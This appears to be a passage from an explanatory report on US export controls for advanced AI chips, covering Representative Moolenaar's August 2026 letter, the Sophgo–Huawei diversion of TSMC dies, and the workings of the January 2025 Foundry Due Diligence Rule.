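# John Moolenaar's August 2026 call to enforce the US rule that chipmakers check their customers

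## How chips are made to order and how US export law reaches them

On August 6, 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary in charge of export controls. He asked Kessler's Bureau of Industry and Security to make clear that the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 remained in effect (House Select Committee on China, 2026). That rule requires companies that manufacture advanced chips to other firms' designs to treat the chips as restricted AI chips unless the chip or the customer passes set checks. It had come into doubt when the department declined to enforce another regulation on which it relied. In November 2026, a new rule, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), repealed the unenforced regulation and left chip designers in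 certain countries fewer ways to pass the checks.

### From the designer to the buyer

Many companies that sell AI chips design them and have a foundry make them. A foundry is a company that makes chips on silicon wafers, often to other companies' designs. The largest is TSMC, in Taiwan. Its customers include Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to Digital Watch's *TSMC struggles to block chip exports to China*.

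An order begins with a design file, which sets out the layout of the circuit. The foundry builds many copies of that circuit side by side on a wafer, and each copy, once cut out, is called a die. Before a buyer can use the die, an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT) has to mount it in a package with electrical connections and check that it works. The package of an AI chip may hold several dies, called chiplets, together with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. The finished chip then goes to the designer or to a server maker, and the server goes to the data center's operator.

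The foundry therefore deals with the designer and may have no contact with the buyer. If the designer has hired its own OSAT, the foundry's work ends when it ships the unpackaged dies, before there is a working chip.

The foundry can check some things itself. It knows the process node, meaning the generation of manufacturing technology, because it runs the process. It can also calculate the maximum number of transistors by multiplying the transistor density of the process by the area of the die, a method that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set out for foundries. If a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimeter and the die measures 450 square millimeters, the die has at most 45 billion transistors. The actual number may be much lower, and in close cases the foundry can run standard design software on the design file to get a better estimate.

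The preamble to the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists several other limits on what the foundry can see. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyze the design file. Even if the foundry can analyze it, it is hard to tell how fast the chip will run. A customer can also order a die with a transistor count just under the level that would raise suspicion, then have an OSAT build it into a package whose performance exceeds the legal limit. For example, a package with two of the 45-billion-transistor dies described above would have 90 billion transistors.

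TSMC described the same limit in its annual report for 2024, telling investors that its place in the supply chain restricts what it can learn about how finished products are used and by whom. It had an obvious interest in saying so. *TSMC Warns of Limits* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that the statement came months after TSMC chips had reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, through intermediaries. But the agency that polices TSMC's exports, which had no reason to make excuses for the company, had come to much the same view three months before TSMC's statement.

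### The agency, its regulations and its licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. Its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Their legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs BIS to control goods and technology that could, among other things, serve military programs threatening the United States or its allies.

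The basic tool is the license requirement, which requires exporters to get BIS's permission before an export. It can depend on the item, destination, recipient or use, and it covers shipments from one foreign country to another as well as shipments out of the United States. BIS reviews applications under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. License exceptions let exporters ship without applying if the shipment meets certain conditions.

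All of this depends on companies knowing when they have to apply for a license. An exporter normally classifies its own product and checks its own customer. To help, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) provides a list of "red flags", which its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes as circumstances suggesting that an item may be headed for an improper use, user or destination. An exporter that finds a red flag has to make inquiries. If the answers do not settle the matter, the exporter should ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a license.

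### Which chips count as restricted

BIS keeps a control list in which each kind of item has a code. The code for the most powerful AI chips is 3A090.a. BIS first controlled such chips in October 2022, then found that some chips just outside the limits could train AI models nearly as well, and redrew the entry in October 2023. The new version turns on a figure called total processing performance (TPP):

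TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. In each operation the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The 2 reflects the datasheet convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together.

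The Bureau of Industry and Security gives an example of a chip exactly at the limit. Its datasheet lists 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is 150 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers gets the same score. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

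A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimeters. A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,400 and 400 square millimeters of advanced logic dies has a density of 6, so 3A090.a covers it. If the dies covered 600 square millimeters, the density would be 4, and the chip would fall under a less strict entry, 3A090.b. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers fall under neither entry if their TPP is below 4,800.

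This definition is awkward for a foundry because it depends on the finished chip's peak speed, which BIS takes to be the highest figure the manufacturer advertises. When a chip is made to order, the foundry will usually get that figure from the designer, who has a motive to understate it.

### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under US law

A die that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to a customer in Asia may never enter the United States. US law still applies to it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain foreign-made goods because of the American technology used to make them. A product qualifies if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself a product of such technology. BIS holds that nobody can make advanced chips without US technology,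 software and tools, so in practice the rule covers chips from every leading foundry.

Under the October 2023 version of the rule, a chip made with American tools was covered only if it was also going to one of the listed groups of countries, or to a company anywhere in the world with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Such a company needed only to be a purchaser or intermediary in the deal. A Taiwanese-made AI chip sold to a German firm with a German parent, for use in Germany, was outside this part of the EAR. The AI Diffusion Rule later extended this coverage to all destinations, and the November 2026 rule kept that extension, as Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

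Coming under the EAR does not in itself mean that a shipment needs a license. It means that BIS may require one.

The Entity List, by contrast, applies to named companies and other organizations. BIS adds them because of specific security or foreign policy concerns, and exporters then need a license to send them the items specified in their entries. Some entries carry a footnote that extends the requirement to foreign-made goods. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, foundries would need a license before sending chips to any of them or to parties acting on their behalf. A listed company can get around the list by ordering through an unlisted one, as Huawei did when it obtained dies from TSMC through a Chinese design firm called Sophgo.

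### The license requirements after October 2023

The 2022 controls applied to China and Macau. The October 2023 rule extended them to more destinations and to some buyers based on their parent company's nationality.

The destinations come from lists in the EAR called country groups. Countries are in D:1 because of national security concerns, in D:4 because of missile proliferation and in D:5 because they are under a US arms embargo. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg counted 22 embargoed countries at the time, including China. The chip rules usually name Macau alongside them. BIS left out countries in these groups that also belong to the more trusted groups A:5 or A:6.

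The nationality test was meant for cases such as a Chinese cloud company that builds a data center in a third country. For chips under 3A090.a that are meant for data centers, the two tests together gave this result:

| Where the chip is going | Buyer with headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau | Any other buyer |
|---|---|---|
| D:5 or Macau | License needed, presumption of denial | License needed, presumption of denial |
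| Other D:1 or D:4 countries, except those in A:5 or A:6 | License needed, presumption of denial | License needed, presumption of approval |
| Rest of the world | License needed if the exporter knows who the buyer is | No license needed |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an exception that let companies export weaker chips, and powerful ones not meant for data centers, to China if they notified the bureau 25 days ahead and it did not object. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

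The bottom-right cell matters most for Moolenaar's letter. An unpackaged die going to an independent designer outside the listed countries needed no license. A customer could also avoid the license requirement by deception, either by hiding a Chinese parent behind a shell company or by understating the chip's performance so that the die seemed not to be a 3A090.a item. The AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed a worldwide license requirement on these shipments, but the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it.

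The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) foresaw part of the problem in 2023, when it added a warning for foundries called red flag 19. It applies when a customer with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country orders a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The foundry must then presume that a license is probably necessary until it establishes otherwise. If it knows that several of its own chiplets will share a package, it must add up their transistors, but it need not count chiplets that another company makes. By January 2025, BIS had concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also reach the 3A090 limits, and that the red flag did not help foundries with those chips.

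### What a chairman can do, and what only BIS can do

A committee chairman has no power over these rules, so in his letter Moolenaar "urges" BIS to act and "requests" a briefing for his staff by August 31. A chairman can publicize the issue, ask questions, and raise the prospect of hearings or legislation if the answers are poor. Congress could write a license requirement into the statute, but both chambers would have to pass a bill.

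The law gives Congress some leverage only in obtaining information. The Bureau of Industry and Security must keep certain licensing data confidential, but it has acknowledged a limited exception for requests from congressional committees with the appropriate jurisdiction. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) announced on July 23, the committee's senior Democrat invoked the Export Control Reform Act to require documents from the Commerce Department about gaps in the chip controls. She went further than Moolenaar, who cited no such power when he wrote two weeks later.

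BIS holds the remaining powers. It can issue guidance on how it interprets an existing rule, which is quick and leaves the rule's text unchanged. It can decide license applications, investigate exporters and penalize them. It can also amend the EAR, often through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The chip rules of 2022, 2023, January 2025 and November 2026 were all interim final rules. The November 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published, and the public had 60 days from then to comment.

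## Huawei's chips from TSMC, ordered by Sophgo (2020 to 2024)

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, fearing that Beijing could use its technology for espionage, which Huawei denies. TSMC kept making chips for Huawei until 2020. That year, Washington blocked Huawei from getting chips made anywhere with US technology or software, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders (Fortune, 2024). TSMC says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020.

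Huawei's Ascend line of AI processors was one of the products that lost its manufacturer. The first Ascend 910, launched in 2019, combined a compute die with an input/output die and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Its successor, the 910B, came out in 2022, when TSMC could no longer lawfully make it without a license. Many outsiders assumed that SMIC, China's largest foundry, was making it instead.

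### Sophgo and its orders

Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer and an affiliate of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. According to Reuters (2024), the two companies share a co-founder, Micree Zhan, and Sophgo's website lists research centers in more than ten cities. Before Sophgo's name came out, Taiwan's economy ministry said the customer in question had been a TSMC client since before the 2020 cutoff, according to AFP's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024).

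The House Select Committee on China dates the orders at issue to 2023 and 2024. It is a little less certain which Sophgo company placed them. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* names Xiamen Sophgo Technologies Ltd., in southeastern China, and credits Reuters, but the Reuters report calls the customer only "Sophgo" and places it in China. The group also had a company in Singapore, but neither report connects that company with the orders.

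Every version of the rules since October 2022 required a license to supply a restricted AI chip to a Chinese customer. Sophgo was openly Chinese, so it would have gained nothing by hiding a Chinese parent. For the order to go through without a license, TSMC had to believe that the chip was not restricted.

In fact the die was probably well over the limit. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the speed of a Huawei system with 384 Ascend 910C processors at 300,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The 910C is the model after the 910B and contains two of the same compute dies. That comes to about 780 trillion operations per processor and 390 trillion per die. The total processing performance of one die is then 390 × 16, or about 6,250, against a limit of 4,800. The die would have had to run almost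 a quarter slower to get under it. (This is the October 2023 definition, so the sum settles nothing about orders that TSMC filled earlier in 2023.)

The only specific account of what Sophgo told TSMC is in Moolenaar's letter, which says that Sophgo ordered the wafers "as if they were their own products" before diverting them to Huawei. The letter adds that Chinese companies and their fronts could at that time simply lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications and final user. It cites SemiAnalysis for the value of the wafers, but gives no order form, declared speed or declared use. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* describes a general concern at BIS that some designers had misrepresented to foundries what their chips could do and what they were for. So Sophgo probably made a false declaration, but its content is not public.

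TSMC may also have had enough information to refuse the orders. In Reuters' *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, argued that the design was visibly meant for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China, especially when the chip might end up with Huawei. BIS's red flag 19, its October 2023 warning to foundries, may also have applied to the later orders, depending on the die's transistor count and how much TSMC knew about the package.

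### The teardown of October 2024

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see how companies made them, opened an Ascend 910B in 2024 and found a die from TSMC inside. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) made the finding public on October 22, citing unnamed people who knew of the unpublished report.

TSMC had already acted. A Taiwanese official told AFP that the company discovered on October 11 that one customer's chips had ended up with Huawei, stopped shipping to that customer and "proactively" notified the American and Taiwanese authorities. The claim about notifying the authorities is consistent with other accounts, but "discovered" somewhat overstates TSMC's role. A source told Reuters that TSMC went to the US government after it learned of TechInsights' finding. If that is right, TSMC's own customer checks had missed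 the diversion, which came to light only because an outside laboratory bought a Huawei processor and cut it open.

Leftover dies from the original 910, made for Huawei before September 2020, cannot explain the find. Die photographs in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* show that the 910B's compute die has fewer cores than the original 910's and a very different layout. Two people also told Reuters that the die matched one that Sophgo had ordered. Huawei's statement leaves room for old stock, since the company said only that it had not produced chips through TSMC after the 2020 restrictions took effect.

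In a statement quoted in TMTPost's *Sophgo Responds to U.S. Chip Export Restrictions*, Sophgo said it had never had "any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei". It also said it had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove this. TSMC declined to discuss Sophgo and repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020, which is true of direct sales even if all of Sophgo's dies went to Huawei.

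TSMC almost certainly made the die. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C as well, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC did not contest the finding, and said in a statement quoted by Notebookcheck that this was the same die TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, not a newer one. (According to Moolenaar's letter, TechInsights found the die in both processors in October 2024, but TechInsights (2025) announced its first analysis of the 910C only in August 2025.) The claim that Sophgo ordered the die comes from unnamed sources, though TSMC's decision to cut off Sophgo supports it. How the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei is unknown, and Reuters said at the time that it could not find out.

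Moolenaar calls Sophgo Huawei's "front company", which goes further than this evidence supports. A front company normally exists to conceal someone else's business, but Sophgo had dealt with TSMC before Huawei needed a front. BIS also later listed the Sophgo companies partly because they were supplying Chinese police and security agencies, which suggests that they had customers of their own. It seems more likely that Sophgo was a real chip company that placed orders for Huawei under its own name, although that would have deceived TSMC just as well.

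### From a letter to the Entity List

BIS began by sending TSMC a letter. Freifeld and Potkin (2024) reported in *US ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips*, citing one source, that the letter restricted shipments to China of chips of 7-nanometer or more advanced design for AI accelerators or graphics processors. TSMC told affected customers that it would suspend their shipments from Monday, November 11, exactly a month after it stopped supplying Sophgo.

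BIS calls this an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a license for particular exports. BIS can send one without writing a regulation. It had sent such letters to Nvidia, AMD and several American toolmakers in 2022 and later turned them into rules for everyone. The TSMC letter affected many Chinese designers with no known connection to Huawei, and Freifeld and Potkin noted that the pause would let US officials look for others who were diverting chips. But the letter applied only to TSMC and, as reported, only to exports to China, so a company outside China that was buying for Huawei could still place an order.

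After the Huawei discovery, TSMC reviewed its client list and dropped PowerAIR, a little-known Singaporean company, over a potential breach of US export controls, according to three people cited in *TSMC cuts ties with Singapore firm over chip found in Huawei processor* (Pan, 2025). PowerAIR is more relevant than Sophgo to the gap that worried Moolenaar in 2026, which concerned designers outside China. But much less is known about PowerAIR, and the reporting describes only "possible involvement".

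On January 15, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was adding Sophgo and PowerAIR to the Entity List. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) lists 14 companies in China, including Xiamen Sophgo, and two in Singapore, PowerAIR and Sophgo's company there. Suppliers need a license to send any of them items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

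BIS said that the 16 companies were helping to develop advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programs, and that they "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". It did not say that any of them had diverted a chip. A listing requires only reasonable cause to believe that a company is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US security or foreign policy interests. The listing is therefore weaker evidence against Sophgo than a court judgment or a settlement would be.

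The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), described companies like Sophgo as acting "at the behest of Beijing". It announced the Foundry Due Diligence Rule on the same day. In August 2026, Alper of Reuters called the rule a response to the Sophgo revelations.

### How many dies Huawei got

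Nobody has published TSMC's shipping records, so every figure for the scale of the diversion is an outside estimate. Three of them are in wide use:

- The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million compute dies for the 910B. It relied on its own unnamed sources, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025).
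- Heim told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. Reuters did not report how he arrived at the number.
- Patel and colleagues gave 2.9 million dies a week later and valued the wafers at about $500 million. SemiAnalysis draws on teardowns and on its own model of the data center industry. This is the estimate that Moolenaar's letter cites.

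The last two figures are so close in number and date that they may share a source. The $500 million may not be independent either, because it could have been derived by halving a penalty that Reuters had reported eight days earlier. Reuters said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, under a formula of up to twice the value of the sales.

The SemiAnalysis figures do at least fit together. If $500 million bought 2.9 million dies, each die cost about $172. Suppose, for illustration, that TSMC charged $10,000 for a 7-nanometer wafer and that the die measured 650 square millimeters, which is large but normal for an AI chip. Then:

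- $500 million buys 50,000 wafers.
- A standard wafer, 300 millimeters across, has room for about 80 such dies once the incomplete ones at the edge are left out.
- 2.9 million dies from 50,000 wafers is 58 per wafer, so about 70% of the dies would have had to work.

That yield is believable for a large die on a mature process. A different wafer price or die size would change it, so we can conclude only that neither figure looks absurd.

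A 910B processor uses one compute die and a 910C uses two. Patel and colleagues estimated that the supply was enough for 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C over 2024 and 2025, which together would use 2.9 million dies. Headlines about "three million AI chips" therefore overstate the number of finished processors by more than a million.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a later SemiAnalysis report, that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those processors would take between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies, some of them from SMIC, so several hundred thousand of TSMC's dies should have been left over at the end of 2025. They expected that stock to run out by about the middle of 2026. Huawei also needed memory for each package, and they thought that memory was by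 then holding Huawei back more than compute dies were.

Even so, the dies mattered a great deal to Huawei because SMIC was struggling to make large dies in quantity. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei would have produced far fewer Ascend chips over two years without its stock of TSMC dies. SemiAnalysis also believes that Huawei has since used shell companies to get network switches and a data center processor made at TSMC. It has offered less evidence for this than for the Ascend dies, and TSMC's statement about the 910C does not address it.

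### The inquiry into TSMC

The Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo by April 2025, when Reuters reported that the penalty could be $1 billion or more. US rules barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and from making certain advanced chips for any customer in China without a license. The second rule may be easier to enforce here, because if the die was over the limit, selling it to Sophgo without a license was a violation whether or not anyone can trace it to Huawei.

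TSMC said it was cooperating and was committed to obeying the law. Jeffrey Kessler, to whom Moolenaar would write in 2026, had told senators at his nomination hearing that the reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei were "a huge concern". But the department had reasons to be cautious, since Washington was in trade talks with Taiwan and TSMC had just promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States.

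The maximum penalty is twice the value of the sales, but companies that settle usually pay far less. In 2023 Seagate paid $300 million over $1.1 billion of hard drives sold to Huawei, or 27% of the sales. In June 2026 Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of sales to Huawei, or 50% (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). At those rates, the penalty on $500 million of wafers would be $136 million or $250 million.

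As of early December 2026, the US government had announced neither a charge against TSMC nor a settlement with it, and had not said that the inquiry was over. Some accounts nevertheless treat the fine as a fact. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", and Notebookcheck later wrote that it had been fined. Both were wrong, or at least premature. The Department of Commerce normally opens such a case with a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond, and Reuters found that the department had taken no public action against TSMC. In his August 2026 letter, Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential". On November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued a statement about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation over Nvidia chips. They cited record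 export penalties and 17 people charged with smuggling semiconductors, but did not mention TSMC.

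## The Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025

When Sophgo ordered Huawei's dies, TSMC could accept a customer's description of a chip unless something about the order raised suspicion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) reversed this with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, published on January 16, 2025. A foundry must now assume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless it has certain kinds of evidence to the contrary, and an ordinary customer's statement is not enough.

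The core of the rule is a note to entry 3A090.a on the control list. The rest mostly supports that note with lists of trusted companies, a procedure for joining those lists and a duty to report to BIS.

### The chips and the presumption

The rule covers logic chips, which process data instead of storing it, if the foundry makes them at the 16/14-nanometer node or a more advanced one. It also covers logic chips with non-planar transistors, in which current runs through a raised structure such as a fin. Most chips that meet one test also meet the other, because foundries generally moved to non-planar transistors at about the 16/14-nanometer node.

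This covers far more than AI chips, including the main processor of almost any recent smartphone or laptop. BIS chose the process node as its starting point because a foundry can verify it immediately.

For each of these chips, the foundry must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that it is meant for data centers. Without the second presumption, a customer whose chip had a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 could call it a gaming processor, and the foundry would have no reason to object.

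If the presumption stands, the foundry needs a license just as it would for a real AI chip. As written, the rule required that license for every destination, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had created a worldwide requirement days earlier in the AI Diffusion Rule. The license table printed in January mistakenly exempted 3A090.a chips from this requirement. BIS corrected the table on February 11 and stated that chips under the presumption were subject to the worldwide requirement from January 31. BIS could still approve exports by granting licenses, and it expected the rule to produce only 375 more applications a year.

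The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs. It covers shipping a chip across a border or transferring it within a foreign country, so it may apply when TSMC sends a die to a packaging company elsewhere in Taiwan. Once designers have the finished chip, they classify it by its actual performance.

The rule took effect on publication, but companies had until January 31, 2025 to comply. Shipments already on their way by then could go ahead under the old terms if they arrived by March 3. If BIS had exempted an item in the previous twelve months from certain license requirements imposed by "is informed" letters, the item stayed exempt.

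### Designers whose word counts

The simplest way for a foundry to overcome the presumption is to use the designer's datasheet. If the designer is "approved" or "authorized", the foundry can rely on the designer's own statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, and can treat the chip as unrestricted if those figures are below the limits of 3A090.a. The foundry still depends on these designers to report the figures honestly.

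Approved designers are companies on a published list, which began with 33 names. Most are large American companies, including Apple, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Boeing and the payments company Block. A few are foreign, such as MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan, Sony of Japan and Infineon of Germany. BIS and the other agencies involved considered factors including each company's record on export controls, history of buying advanced chips, ability to prevent diversion and headquarters location.

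Authorized designers go through no such review and qualify mainly by location. A designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of US allies and other members of export control agreements. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be located in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, and the designer must give the foundry certain information to pass on to BIS. Singapore is in neither A:1 nor A:5, so a Singaporean company such as PowerAIR could not have qualified.

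The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that governments in the qualifying places share the US interest in preventing diversion, and that companies based there are less likely to misstate what their chips can do. BIS also had a commercial reason for the category, which let most orders continue without a license because, according to the agency, customers in these places provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue.

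Authorized status was meant to be temporary. Until April 13, 2026, every designer that met the conditions had it. After that date, a designer would also need to have applied for approved status, and its authorization would end 180 days after it applied. Read literally, this penalized companies that applied early, because a designer that applied before October 15, 2025 and was still waiting for an answer on April 13 would already have used up its 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) later moved the April 13 date to December 31, 2026.

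A designer's approved or authorized status also makes it easier to export chips that actually exceed the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule contained exceptions that let companies ship restricted chips without a license to certain trusted buyers, or to private companies outside China for use in manufacturing. For 3A090.a chips, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule confined these exceptions to chips from approved or authorized designers. TSMC could therefore use the exceptions for an Nvidia processor, but not for an identical processor from a designer with neither status.

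### How a company gets approved

A designer or OSAT that wants to join the approved list emails BIS a request for an advisory opinion, the procedure by which companies ask how the rules apply to them. The request has to cover:

- the company's names, all its addresses, its owners, its subsidiaries and any ties to governments or armed forces
- the advanced logic chips it expects to design, package or test, with their specifications and intended uses
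- how it will keep records, along with a signed promise to follow the rules and to let US officials inspect its sites.

The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department chairs the committee, and the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury also sit on it. The committee considers whether the company has kept to appropriate end uses, how well it has complied with US export controls, whether it can guard against diversion, and what export controls its home country has.

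Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot apply. BIS explained that they might face heavy pressure to give foundries false information. A company with no experience in chips, such as a start-up, can apply if it has credible plans. A company that is refused faces no new license requirement and can apply again. An approved company must report any material change, and the committee can suspend or revoke its status.

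It is less clear whether a designer of ordinary chips is supposed to apply at all. In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes applicants as designers that plan to produce chips under 3A090.a, but the legal text has no such condition. This matters because a designer of phone processors, whose chips fall outside 3A090.a, would want a foundry to be able to accept its datasheets.

### The vetting form and the quarterly reports

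Because the US government has not reviewed authorized designers, the foundry has to do more of the checking. It must obtain a completed "know your customer" form for each designer, with 21 yes-or-no questions. Any "yes" counts as a red flag until the foundry resolves it, and the form has a column for explaining how.

Some of the questions are about whether the company is real. Does it lack a website? Is its website hosted in a different region from its office? Do public records show only a handful of employees, though it claims to be large? Others concern its connections, such as a parent or subsidiary based in a D:5 country, or senior managers it shares with a company on a US government screening list. The rest are about the order. Is it too large for the company? Is the price above the market rate? Does the payment come from an uninvolved party in a third country?

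The foundry sends the form to BIS with a quarterly report that gives the designer's name, address and contact person, the products concerned and the number of chips sold. The reports cover chips that fall under 3A090.a or that the foundry must presume fall under it. The reporting periods end in January, April, July and October, and each report is due about a month later. The first report was due on May 31, 2025. Its period began on January 15 according to the legal text, but on January 31 according to BIS's introduction. Foundries do not have to report on approved designers, but BIS can require this if one becomes a concern.

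BIS placed the duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, while there are many designers. It estimated that the rule's new requests and reports would total 1,704 submissions and take 385 hours, or about 14 minutes each. That looks low, because a form can require a foundry to trace a customer's owners, managers and payments.

### Counting transistors

If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry cannot rely on the designer's datasheet under the rule. It must instead get a transistor count for the finished package from the company that packages the chip. That company can be the foundry itself, if it does the packaging outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or an approved OSAT. The original list of approved OSATs had 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung, Intel and TSMC.

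The foundry or OSAT must attest that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. It may contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM). For packages without HBM the limit rises over time:

| Year in which the shipment is completed | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion as written |
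| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The dip in 2028 is probably a mistake. The text sets a limit of 35 billion for shipments "completed in 2027" and 40 billion from 2029, but doesn't mention 2028. BIS most likely meant the 35 billion limit to last for two years, but it reprinted the same wording in its February correction.

BIS did not explain the increases. They are probably there because ordinary processors gain transistors with each generation, so a fixed limit would catch more of them over time. HBM is a useful dividing line because powerful AI chips usually need it and most consumer chips don't.

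Foundries and OSATs estimate the transistor count by the 2023 method, using density and area or, in close cases, the design file. They add up the counts for all advanced logic dies in the package, including those from other foundries, but exclude memory dies and dies made on older processes. The new test is stricter than red flag 19, which excludes dies from other foundries.

BIS relied on the packager because the packager, unlike a foundry that ships bare dies, knows what goes into the package. BIS trusted the approved OSATs to report this accurately because it had checked each one using public and government information.

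This part of the text has two oddities. The foundry's own packaging must take place outside the D:5 countries, but the note sets no such condition for an approved OSAT, which may have plants in China. Another sentence, read literally, requires a foundry to presume that a chip is restricted if the package has *fewer* than 30 billion transistors. BIS's introduction states the test correctly, so the error probably didn't mislead anyone for long, but the February correction repeated it.

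Both ways of using a transistor count were available regardless of the designer's nationality. Under this rule, a Chinese company could still have TSMC make a 7-nanometer phone processor in 2025 if TSMC or an approved OSAT packaged it and the count was low enough. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS narrowed these options in November 2026 for designers that are neither approved nor authorized.

### An order for a 7-nanometer chip

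Suppose a small Singaporean company with neither status designs a chip for security cameras and asks TSMC to make it in 2026, using a 7-nanometer process that fits 100 million transistors into a square millimeter.

The die measures 150 square millimeters, so TSMC counts 15 billion transistors. The customer's datasheet shows that the chip is far too slow to fall under 3A090.a, but TSMC cannot use it. If TSMC packages the chip in Taiwan, it can attest to the count itself and ship without a license. It can also send the die to an approved packaging firm (OSAT) that will attest to the same count. But if the customer has already hired a packaging firm that is not on the approved list, TSMC needs a license to ship the die, even though the count is half the limit.

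The next year's model has a larger die of 360 square millimeters, which gives 36 billion transistors, so the presumption stands. If its contract allows, TSMC can check the design file for a lower number. An estimate of 28 billion would overcome the presumption. If the estimate is still 36 billion, TSMC needs a license wherever the chip is going, even under the 2027 limit of 35 billion. From 2029 the chip would pass if it had no HBM.

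The larger chip may still be far below the performance limits of 3A090.a, since camera processors use many of their transistors for things other than fast arithmetic. The company can then seek approved status, have TSMC apply for a license or make the chip smaller. Splitting the design into chiplets would not work, because three of the original 15-billion-transistor dies in one package would count as 45 billion transistors.

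### What industry objected to

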